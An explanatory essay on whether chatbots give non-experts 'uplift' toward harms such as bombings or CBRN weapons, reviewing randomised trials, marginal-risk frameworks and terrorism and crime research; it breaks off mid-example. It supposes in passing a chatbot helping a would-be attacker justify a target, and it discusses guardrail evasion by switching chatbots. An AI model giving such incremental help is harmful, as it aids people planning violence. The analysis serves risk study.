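# Do chatbots make harmful public information more usable? The evidence on uplift for non-experts

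## What uplift means when the information is already public

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in plain language on almost any subject, including dangerous ones. Since 2023, AI companies, research institutes and government laboratories have tried to establish whether these systems help people without expertise plan or carry out serious harm. Researchers call that help "uplift". It is hard to define when a chatbot's answer draws only on books, articles and web pages that anyone can already find.

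Suppose a manual for some harmful act has been online for fifteen years, and anyone can download it in a minute. A chatbot will now put the manual's jargon into ordinary words, answer follow-up questions and pick out the chapters that fit the reader's circumstances. This adds no new information about the act, but people who study misuse disagree about whether it makes anyone more able to commit it. Some of their disagreement is about facts, and a fair amount comes from using the words "available" and "uplift" in different senses.

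### Availability, accessibility and the baseline

Information is available if anyone can lawfully or practically obtain it from public sources. The manual meets this definition. Accessibility is how much time, skill and judgement a person needs to find, understand and apply the information, and fully available information can still be hard to access in this sense. Tax law is public, for example, but many people still pay an accountant. Judgement matters as much as reading ability because public sources on a technical subject often contradict one another or leave out steps, and a newcomer cannot easily tell which to trust.

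Uplift is how much more a person can do with access to a chatbot than with the other tools available to them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use nearly this definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They add that a model may reduce the time, skill, judgement or practical know-how a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan, so on their account a chatbot can give uplift without disclosing anything new.

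The comparative idea is older than their study. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging openly published models by their "marginal risk", the risk they add relative to existing technologies, and found the research of the time insufficient to determine its size. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds little if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and most current evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically. Being cheap and accessible is a stricter condition than being public, and the fifteen-year-old manual, though public, may well not meet it.

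Every such comparison needs a baseline, which is the tools and time the comparison person has, usually ordinary internet search without a chatbot. Uplift depends on that baseline, so the same chatbot may help a lot compared with one afternoon on a search engine but add nothing for someone with a month and a good library. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of this kind. One pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before the AI assistant Copilot arrived, so any gain from Copilot is a gain over autocomplete. The baseline also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built into them, so people in an "internet only" comparison group may still be using AI.

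Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer, because some of these studies find no gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word presupposes improvement, when access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is fair, but companies already use the word in the rules they set for their products. Anthropic does not want its model Claude to generate content that would give "real uplift" to people seeking to cause significant loss of life, even if the particular user probably has a legitimate purpose. That phrase covers much less if it means an advantage over what a search engine offers than if it includes any fact with a dangerous use, which would take in parts of ordinary textbooks.

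### Non-experts, plans and practical skill

A non-expert is a person with little or no training in the task, but studies draw the line in different places. For their biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. Their nuclear scenarios had no minimum requirement. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done hands-on laboratory biology. National laboratory employees probably cope with technical prose better than most people, so a result for them may not apply to a teenager who also lacks bench experience.

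Operational planning means working out how to carry out an act, including its target, means, timing and logistics, and how to avoid detection. Much of it has nothing to do with science. Gupta and colleagues therefore had technical specialists grade the scientific steps of each plan, and a separate group with backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing grade the operational steps. The model's effects on the two parts often differed, which is a reason to distrust any single score for the whole plan.

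Tacit knowledge is know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, such as a baker's sense of when dough has been kneaded enough. No manual contains all of it, so a reader may understand every page and still fail. It makes up a good part of scarce expertise, the competence that few people have and that normally takes years of training. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift, such as help with describing a scheme, from "real uplift", a gain in what an untrained person can physically do in a laboratory. Anthropic uses "real uplift" more broadly.

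### What a model knows, what it says and what a person achieves

Alarming reports about chatbots tend to conflate what a model can produce, how readily it answers harmful requests, and what a person achieves with its answers. Developers usually measure what a model can produce without restrictions by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. How readily it answers harmful requests depends on guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse them or limit its answers. Testers measure this by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a chatbot answers instead of refusing. What a person achieves also depends on the person, so nobody can infer it from the model alone.

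A high score on one of these measures does not imply a high score on another. For example, a weak model without guardrails may answer every request but get the answers wrong, and strict guardrails may stop a very capable model from giving a would-be attacker any help. A compliance rate of 30% means that a chatbot answered 30% of the requests. It does not show whether those answers were correct or better than what the same person would have found in a search. A compliance rate can also miss help that no tester would flag, such as an explanation of a difficult but innocent-looking paragraph.

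Intuition fails most often in assuming that a good answer will lead to a better result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a high benchmark score does not imply that users of the model will perform better on real tasks. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts judged some of the model's instruction to be as good as a specialist teacher's in all four weapon categories, but participants' plans improved enough to cross the study's threshold in only one. The obstacles at Los Alamos were more mundane. While the team was designing its experiment, a version of ChatGPT that worked with sound and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A later model, ChatGPT o1, seemed to fix this, but users complained that sifting through its long answers slowed the work down.

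### From intent to a completed act

Even a proven gain in what people can do is some distance from a change in the number of attacks. A simple chain of factors shows the distance:

**completed acts = people with intent × share who attempt × share with an adequate plan × share who can execute it × share not stopped**

Each share applies to the people left from the step before. In an invented example, 10,000 people have intent and 1% of them (100) make an attempt. A fifth of those (20) have an adequate plan, and a tenth of that group (2) can execute it. The authorities stop one of the two, leaving one completed act.

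Now suppose a chatbot raises the share with an adequate plan from 20% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the average number of completed acts rises by half, from 1 to 1.5. But the success rate at later steps would probably fall, because the ten additional people could not have produced a plan unaided and may also be less skilled at the bench or in the field. If only 5% of them can execute their plans, the average rises only to 1.25. Multiplying a measured gain through the chain can therefore overstate its effect.

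The chain also shows why the answer depends on the kind of act. If an attack is so crude that 90% of those who attempt it already have an adequate plan, a perfect planning assistant can raise the total by at most about a ninth. Better plans also achieve next to nothing for an act that demands skills almost nobody has, unless the share of people who can carry them out rises too.

The main views about chatbots and public information differ over which factor changes. One is that the information was available anyway, so a chatbot leaves every factor roughly where books and search engines had already put it. Another is that easier access is itself an increase in capability, so a chatbot raises the share with an adequate plan, and perhaps also the share who attempt, because the work looks less daunting. A third is that the concern should be scarce expertise, so the factor to watch is the share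 who can execute, especially for acts where that share is now close to zero and the harm would be very large.

Risk analysts use chains of the same type. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success across the required steps and the damage from each success. They estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how far AI shifts each one. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separates "volume uplift" (more attacks) from "efficacy uplift" (a better chance that an attack succeeds) and adds "target uplift" (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims). The chain above leaves out target uplift because it counts acts and ignores their size, so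 it would miss a chatbot that made the acts worse without changing their number. The inputs to such models are also uncertain, because data on harm that can be linked directly to AI use remain scarce and Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgement instead.

### Absolute and relative uplift

The same result can sound trivial or alarming depending on whether it is reported as absolute or relative uplift. Absolute uplift is the difference between two success rates in percentage points, and relative uplift is their ratio.

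| Success without a chatbot | Success with a chatbot | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Additional successes per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 times | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3 times | 20 |

The rare task shows twice the relative uplift and one twenty-fifth of the absolute uplift. The relative figure carries through the chain, since tripling any one share triples the number of completed acts if the other shares stay the same. The absolute figure is how many more people succeed. For a minor offence, 500 more people succeeding is plainly worse than 20 more. For an act that could kill thousands, 20 more people able to do it would be grave, and "0.2 points" would describe the change poorly.

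Thresholds can obscure this choice. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means 10 percentage points, so neither row of the table would qualify, and a tripling from a very low starting point never could. This kind of rule helps avoid overreacting to noise, but it suits common tasks better than rare and catastrophic ones.

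### Reading a trial

Most of the direct evidence on uplift comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use a chatbot and others to a control group without one. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent and motivation, including in ways nobody measured. If their results then differ by more than chance would readily produce, access to the chatbot is the likely cause.

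The size of the difference that chance alone can produce depends on how many people are in the trial. A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data. If the trial were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, the trial has not ruled out that the chatbot made no difference.

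In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees a routine, harmless task with bacteria that took about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the chatbot finished at the first attempt, against one of the five without. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate, but it is also compatible with no uplift. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval from about 16 points worse to about 73 points better. If four of the ten would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still split those four at least as unevenly as three to one about half the time. The team describes the pilot as too small for statistically significant results.

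*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests that a sound claim should fit into one sentence that names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. The Los Alamos claim would be that, among ten laboratory employees new to bench biology, access to ChatGPT o1 changed first-attempt completion by 40 points (−16 to +73), compared with internet access alone, over about three days. Newspaper claims that a chatbot "triples" somebody's ability can rarely be restated in this form. The guidelines also point out that an average effect near zero can conceal large gains for a few participants, and those few may be the people who matter for misuse.

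Trials also cover only part of the chain. A planning trial compares written plans or answers made with and without a chatbot, which helps estimate the share of people with an adequate plan. A hands-on trial compares tasks carried out with and without a chatbot, which helps estimate the share who can execute a plan. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to want to do harm, so evidence on how many people intend harm, attempt it or are stopped by the authorities has to come from real cases.

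## The view that the information was available anyway

The argument that dangerous information was available anyway predates chatbots. In May 1995, a few weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, American politicians debated restricting bomb-making instructions on the internet. Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former US attorney, called a ban futile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*. He expected would-be terrorists to avoid the internet, where the authorities might trace them, and to read about explosives in a library. He displayed a Department of Agriculture manual to make his point. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted tighter controls, distinguished free speech from "teaching someone how to kill".

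The modern version of the argument is that a chatbot adds little risk because its knowledge comes from public text, a search engine returns much the same material, and anyone determined enough to attempt an attack would eventually find it. AI companies have said something similar in statements after attacks, and some AI laws exempt information that is already public. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that finding and understanding information was never what held most attackers back.

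### Models learned from public text

A model cannot repeat a document that was neither in its training data nor retrieved by its search tools, and most of the material it draws on was on the open web or in books. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian apply this to attack planning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They write that much of the relevant information is already online, and that the main change is that AI organises and personalises it faster. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), Broekaert and Clarke studied online discussions among Islamic State supporters and found few about using AI for operational planning. In those few, supporters typically used AI much as other people do, to break complicated existing material into practical steps.

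The obvious objection is that public facts can be combined into something no public page contains. A model trained on thousands of articles may answer a question that nobody has posted, which goes beyond retrieval. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves report recent assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperformed highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

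Defenders of the view can reply that most attacks don't require hard-to-find information. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and people have written about both at length. This reply works for common methods but is much weaker for the few technical subjects where public sources are incomplete and a model might fill the gaps.

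### A search returns much the same

The best evidence for this premise predates Google. Congress ordered a study in 1996, and the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions for making bombs. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject. The FBI's explosives unit had also collected about 48 underground publications, all easy to buy. One member of the study committee found more than 110 texts on a single website.

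The department did not conclude that this was harmless. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered literature that the suspects had obtained from the internet. So although Tuerkheimer may have been right that libraries held the information, he was wrong about where people would look for it. The FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms expected published instructions to keep playing a significant role in attacks.

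Their evidence for that role was mostly circumstantial. Owning a manual does not prove that the owner used it, or that the attack would have failed without it. Bombing incidents in the United States increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI survey that reported this had not tried to link the increase to the spread of instructions. The department admitted that it had "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, if any, was due to the instructions. Congress nevertheless passed a law against distributing such information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or with the knowledge that a particular recipient plans to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the department's study helped the law pass after concerns about free speech had long delayed it.

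The instructions were available, but not necessarily usable by beginners. The department's examples include two boys, aged 11 and 14, who burned themselves badly while following instructions from the internet. If a chatbot sorts good sources from bad for beginners, then a search does not return "much the same" for them in practice.

The reply is that chatbots also make mistakes, which a beginner may not spot. Kapoor and colleagues cite two trials from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those trials support the premise for the models of the time, which developers have long since replaced.

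### A determined person would find it

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 terrorists who acted alone or nearly so, and found that 46% had learned aspects of their attack method from online sources. The share was 65% among those inspired by al-Qaeda and 37% among right-wing attackers. In a later comparison of lone actors, Gill and Corner (2015) concluded that the internet had changed how these attackers radicalised and learned without increasing their number. Gill and Corner described the internet as a substitute for other forms of communication, and said it did not necessarily make attackers more capable.

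Gill, Corner and colleagues, in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), then examined 223 people active in the United Kingdom since 1990 who had been convicted of terrorism or had died committing it. Offenders who planned an attack were significantly more likely to have learned online than those who only gave material support. Learning online was also significantly more common among those who carried out lethal attacks or used improvised explosives, and significantly less common among those who committed unarmed assaults. Attackers seem to look things up when their method requires it. The researchers called the internet "largely a facilitative tool" and found that attack planning did not depend on it.

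This fits the premise well, but the data have two weaknesses. The researchers worked from court documents and press reports, which rarely mention what an offender did not do. They recorded a "no" whenever they lacked enough information for a "yes", so the true shares are probably higher than the recorded ones. The more serious weakness is that the sample contains only people who got far enough to be convicted or killed, and leaves out anyone who gave up earlier, for example after reading several contradictory manuals.

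The premise may therefore be true of determined people, but a tool that saves effort matters most to those who are less determined. Supporters of the view can answer that anyone who gives up at the reading stage would probably also give up at one of the harder stages that follow. That is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

### Why manuals are not enough

Michael Kenney's work gives the fullest defence of the unstated premise that information was never the main obstacle. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) challenged the belief that terrorists could train themselves online. He used two Greek terms to distinguish *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a person can write down in explicit steps, from *mētis*, tacit knowledge that includes familiarity with a particular place. Manuals and websites spread *techne* quite well but *mētis* badly. Kenney thought this was a likely reason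 why al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training.

Kenney had spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts, and described the results in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Education was a poor guide to competence. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked skills that the petty criminals behind the 2005 London bombings had. Fighting experience did not always help with other tasks either. Two veteran fighters whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the September 11 attacks struggled to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and complete flight training. Al-Qaeda replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years.

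Practice is the only remedy, but rehearsing with weapons or explosives draws the attention of neighbours, informants and the police. Some groups therefore let trainees fire a weapon only on the last day of a course, which keeps them hidden but leaves them unskilled. Even a good manual does not resolve this conflict between secrecy and skill.

The same is true of nuclear weapons, an extreme case. By 1997, the U.S. Department of Justice knew of about 117 threats to detonate a nuclear device made since 1970. Roughly half contained sketches or phrases taken from public sources, including thrillers. The department knew of no one who had built a working device from published information.

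Kenney, however, was writing about texts, which readers cannot question. A chatbot user can describe what went wrong and ask why, and Byman and Subrahmanian list this kind of back-and-forth among the ways AI could assist planning. The user still has to notice the fault, describe it properly and try again, with the exposure that involves. Only a hands-on trial can settle whether such exchanges teach any practical skill.

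Kenney's own cases point to another limit of his argument, which is less reassuring about people planning an attack where they live than about foreign fighters sent to an unfamiliar city. The 2005 London bombers had grown up in Britain, so they already knew how to move around the country and buy what they needed without attracting attention. Two of them had obtained technical instruction in Pakistan. Attackers like these have the practical knowledge of a place but lack the technical knowledge, which is the kind that text conveys best.

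### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the later insistence on comparing chatbots with search engines goes back to the "marginal risk" framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the idea to an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers. That brief proposed closed models as a second possible comparison. The full framework, which draws on threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

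1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, explains how someone would carry it out, and specifies who that person is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** This is the harm that already occurs, or could occur, without open models.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These include technical measures such as spam filters as well as laws and policing.
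4. **Show the marginal risk.** Given the first three steps, the analyst presents evidence of what the model adds. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia only duplicates a risk that exists already.
5. **Assess how easily society could defend against the addition.** Defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Examples are how quickly models will improve and how readily attackers will take them up.

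By this standard, showing that some information is public is a small part of an analysis. It belongs to the second step and doesn't address the fourth. Alarming claims can also fall short of this standard. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to show an increased risk.

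They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and real cases of harm followed. Ease of use mattered a great deal in this case, although on the available-anyway view the new tools should have made little difference, because the old ones could already produce such images.

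This may be because someone committing image abuse has almost nothing left to do once the software works, whereas a bomber must still acquire materials, assemble the device and avoid detection, and many plots fail at those stages. The example therefore shows that making an existing tool easier to use can add risk, but not that chatbots will increase bombings.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Until someone collects the evidence that the fourth step requires, it is easy to confuse "no demonstrated marginal risk" with "no marginal risk", and people who argue that chatbots add little risk sometimes do.

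### What terrorists want from a tool

The most developed recent defence of the view comes from Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, in a May 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They use affordance theory, which the psychologist James J. Gibson developed to describe what an environment offers to an animal or person. A tree can offer food, shelter or a lookout, depending on who uses it. In the same way, what a technology offers depends on its users as well as its features. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a cheap Swiss parking timer in a way that its makers presumably never imagined.

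Some affordances are false, in that a tool may appear to offer something it cannot deliver, either because the user has misunderstood it or because it does not work. The paper notes that hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, may cause trouble for terrorists. In a harmless case, the ChatGPT version used by Los Alamos volunteers told them to press a red button that did not exist, but an attacker who relied on a similar mistake might discover it too late.

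Glazzard and his co-authors take the 19 characteristics in two existing lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists and reduce them to capability, availability and effect. They concede that nobody has empirically validated either list. On capability, they find that generative AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but that case studies so far show gains in efficiency and no new kinds of planning. Terrorists could already do much of their reconnaissance from a laptop. On effect, they doubt that more propaganda leads to more recruits, since audiences have limited attention and tend to resist persuasion.

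History supports their scepticism about exotic methods. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. Politicians later warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but researchers still cannot confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers turned to knives and vehicles. According to the paper, terrorists adopt new communication technologies early but prefer attack methods that are cheap, easy and already at hand.

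That preference is evidence against a sudden turn to engineered pathogens, but much weaker evidence against the use of chatbots, which are themselves cheap, easy to use and already available. A terrorist who avoids complicated weapons may still ask a chatbot to help plan a simple attack. The paper finds that language models meet the criteria for availability, although internet access remains rare in some countries with severe terrorist threats, such as Chad, where 13% of people were online in 2025.

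The Combating Terrorism Center article concedes most on research and reconnaissance. A group planning to attack a well-protected site could get more and better information, more quickly, from a language model than from an official website or a Wikipedia entry. The article calls the gains in this area clear and "curiously under-researched". It cites a systematic review of AI and terrorism that identified 28 studies, only one of which considered, in passing, how terrorists might benefit from easier access to information. "Limited evidence" of greater capability is therefore a weak finding here, because hardly anyone has looked. The article argues well against building policy on imagined catastrophes, but it gives much less support for the claim that ordinary attack planning will stay as it was.

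### Slow adoption

If chatbots gave terrorists a large advantage, one would expect terrorists to have adopted them quickly. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, found that they had not, and described their use of generative AI as ad hoc and experimental. An Islamic State branch attracted attention in 2024 with AI-generated news bulletins, but the format did not become routine. Only about 2% of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025 contained AI-generated content. On planning, Wells concluded that none of the publicly available cases seemed to show AI providing anything difficult to obtain by other means.

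He tested several explanations by comparing terrorists with organised criminals, who adopted the same tools much faster. Lack of money or skill explains little, because many of the tools are free and designed for beginners. Ageing hierarchies can't be the whole answer either, since some long-established criminal groups have adapted well. Terrorists do face ideological objections that criminals don't. They may also find their existing methods good enough.

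The comparison fits poorly with the available-anyway view. Fraudsters had email, telephones and forged documents long before generative AI, yet Wells still judged that it had made several kinds of fraud significantly easier. Fraud, like image abuse, depends mostly on producing something convincing. Slow adoption by terrorists may therefore reflect how little of terrorism consists of producing text and images. That claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that AI adds nothing to what people could already do.

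Slow adoption is also weak evidence about the future. According to Broekaert and Clarke, violent groups typically experiment badly with a new technology at first, then refine their methods, and only later make a breakthrough that prompts the authorities to respond. Adoption would start slowly whether or not that breakthrough ever came. Broekaert and Clarke also argue that few plots involving chatbots are known because many foiled plots never become public. They expect AI to make the more likely forms of terrorism only moderately worse, but warn that small gains in efficiency can compound.

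Wells himself expected more cases because hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, many of them instead of a search engine, and terrorists are likely to do the same. Chat logs will therefore turn up more often in investigations, as search histories did before them, even if chatbots give attackers no additional capability. To tell whether a chatbot made an attacker more capable, investigators would need to work out what that person could have done without it, and public accounts of attacks rarely contain enough detail for that.

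## The view that easier access is itself an increase in capability

Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), he says chatbots change "speed, ease and comprehensiveness", so people who used to lack the time, resources or ability now get much further. He accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information anyway. But he worries more about the conversation than the content, and considers having a bomb-making coach very different from finding a bomb-making manual.

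Europol, the European Union's police agency, took a similar position in March 2023. It wrote that everything ChatGPT provided was already free on the internet. But according to IAPP's *Europol report warns against criminal uses of generative AI* (2023), the agency thought that answering users' questions with specific steps made it significantly easier for them to understand and commit various crimes. On this view, the effort of using public information used to keep many people from doing harm, so a tool that removes that effort makes more people capable of harm, even if it reveals no secrets.

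### Where the effort goes

Suppose a tenant's boiler loses pressure every night. The information needed to deal with it is public, including the manufacturer's manual, some videos and twenty years of forum posts. But the tenant has to find the right page, and search works best for people who know the technical term. Someone who has never heard of an expansion vessel can only describe a pressure gauge needle that drops overnight. A chatbot can supply the term from that description.

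The sources then disagree. One person on a forum blames a leak, another blames a worn part, and a third recommends topping up the water every week. A heating engineer would know which answer fits the symptoms. A chatbot can also compare the answers, though not always correctly, and suggest a check that would rule one out. Even good sources may need combining, because the boiler manual and the thermostat leaflet each cover only one device.

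Manufacturers also write for all their customers, so a manual may cover six versions of the boiler and the tenant must work out which pages apply to theirs. If the tenant gives the model number, a chatbot can leave out the other five versions. It can also translate the manual if the only complete copy is in German, and rewrite an engineer's technical language in plain English.

A patient reader could do all of this over a weekend with a dictionary, but a book cannot respond to what happens when the reader tries something. If the tenant follows the instructions and the needle goes past the red line, the chatbot can explain why and what to do about it. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, gives this ability particular weight because he thinks repeated failure makes many would-be attackers stop.

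A chatbot may also make a person less likely to give up. Most tenants trying to fix their heating would call a plumber after a third cold evening, but one whose chatbot describes the fault as common and suggests something small to try before bed may keep trying for a fourth.

Chatbots plausibly save users effort, but the amount is uncertain. A good search engine already does some of the finding and translating, so only experiments that compare chatbots with search engines can show how much more effort a chatbot saves.

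### Small increments over a long exchange

Hadley thinks the search-engine objection assumes that a single disclosure suddenly enables someone to build a device they couldn't build before. He expects the help to come in smaller amounts. A chatbot that refuses to give dangerous instructions may still help a person justify the choice of a target, clear up a misunderstanding or overcome a doubt. He argues that this help compounds over a long conversation.

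The arithmetic partly supports him. If a project has ten obstacles and 80% of the people who reach each one get past it, about 11% get past all ten. If a chatbot raises the share at each obstacle to 85%, about 20% do. Ten improvements, each too small for most tests to detect, almost double the total. But bad advice that lowers the share at each obstacle to 75% cuts the total to about 6%.

The argument therefore holds only if the nudges help on average, which is hard to check. A test that grades one answer at a time, as Tech Against Terrorism's own benchmark does, cannot detect this effect. CSIS also expects the result of terrorists' use of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", but that is a forecast.

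### What criminologists found about effort

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether easier crimes mean more crime. In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, Ronald Clarke (2012) describes a discipline that mostly explained crime by offenders' dispositions, such as the effects of a deprived childhood. On that view, an easy opportunity affects when and where someone offends, but not whether they do. In the 1980s Clarke and Derek Cornish developed the rational choice perspective, which holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however roughly. Situational crime prevention applies this by making particular offences harder, riskier or less rewarding. Its critics expected displacement, meaning that offenders would move to another target or method.

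Evidence on steering locks supports both sides. In England only new cars had them, and thieves turned to older cars. In Germany, where every car had one, thefts fell immediately and stayed down. Guardrails on one company's chatbot may similarly send users to a rival's chatbot if it will answer the same question.

Helmet laws unintentionally reduced motorcycle theft, because people who steal a motorcycle on impulse rarely have a helmet with them and a rider without one is conspicuous. In Germany, thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, as the authorities gradually enforced the law. Clarke sees little consistent evidence that thieves switched to cars or bicycles. Thefts of both rose in the first two or three years, so some thieves may have switched at first. But car and bicycle thefts then fell back, while motorcycle thefts continued to drop.

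The same can happen with planned crimes. Mobile phone cloning cost American companies up to $800 million in 1996, but they later eliminated it by changing their systems. Clarke reports no sign that the fraudsters moved to the next most common type of mobile phone fraud.

Research on suicide suggests that small obstacles can matter even for people with a very strong motive. In 1958 domestic gas accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales. Over the next two decades the gas industry switched to non-poisonous gas, mainly to save money. Gas suicides fell from 2,637 a year to 8, and total suicides from 5,298 to 3,944. Suicides by other methods rose by almost 1,300, but people switching from gas may not explain all of this rise, because nearly two thirds of it had happened by 1964, when gas deaths had completed only about a fifth of their fall. The effect seemed weaker in Scotland and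 the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that an unrelated rise in other suicides had masked it there.

These cases are not unusual. Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational prevention and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, they found that benefits instead spread beyond the places or offences the measure covered. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends treating these figures as a general guide, because reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with either effect.

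The research shows fairly convincingly that effort can determine whether someone offends at all. It applies less directly to chatbots, because most of it tests what happens when an offence becomes harder to commit at the time, whereas a chatbot makes the preparation easier, perhaps weeks before the offence. Clarke also makes claims about easier crime, for example that a growing number of opportunities can draw in people with no previous inclination to offend, but he acknowledges that the evidence for such claims needs strengthening.

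Clarke also applied the approach to terrorism, with Graeme Newman. Their list of what makes an attack method attractive is one of the two unvalidated lists that Glazzard and his co-authors combined. It has separate entries for "obtainable" and "uncomplicated", which matches the distinction between access and ease that the easier-access view requires.

### When hacking became easier

In computer crime, the effort did fall. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, which was partly bravado but reflected real skill. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) contrasts them with "script kiddies", who understood little about computers and ran tools that other people had written. Once those tools were widespread, the number of potential attackers rose.

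In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) points out that AI coding tools have let some people who were not engineers build software. He expects AI to have a similar effect on violence, mainly through drones and other weapons that can act autonomously. He argues that making the least capable people more capable matters as much as extending what the most capable can do, and he is concerned about "relatively uncommitted people", whom the effort used to deter. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, and now has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of an AI safety company.

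But a script does the work for its user, whereas a chatbot that explains a manual leaves most of the work to the reader. This may be why *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how cybercriminals were adopting AI coding assistants, found that those with little skill got little use from the assistants compared with ready-made scripts. The assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, by replacing older ways of checking for errors and looking up code. Cybercrime has an unusually large stock of ready-made tools, so unskilled people may gain more in fields that have none. Still, the finding is awkward for this view because it suggests that the people who most need help can't always use it.

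### An invented example: 1,000 people

How much a saving of effort matters depends on how many people finish who would otherwise have given up. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people who intend to commit some harmful act, each person has a limit on the hours they will spend before giving up.

The example borrows its limits from Klempner, who says that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. He presents no data for this rule, and he works for Alice, an AI trust and safety company, so the rule is here only to make the sums definite. If all 1,000 people will spend 10 hours, then 500 will spend 20 and 250 will spend 40. In general, for acts that need at least 10 hours:

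**people who attempt = 10,000 ÷ hours needed**

Suppose a simple act and a difficult one each require 80 hours of research, which a chatbot reduces to 30. The simple act needs another 20 hours of practical work, and half of those who attempt it can carry it out. The difficult act needs another 420 hours of practical work, and only 5% can carry it out. For simplicity, suppose also that the police stop nobody.

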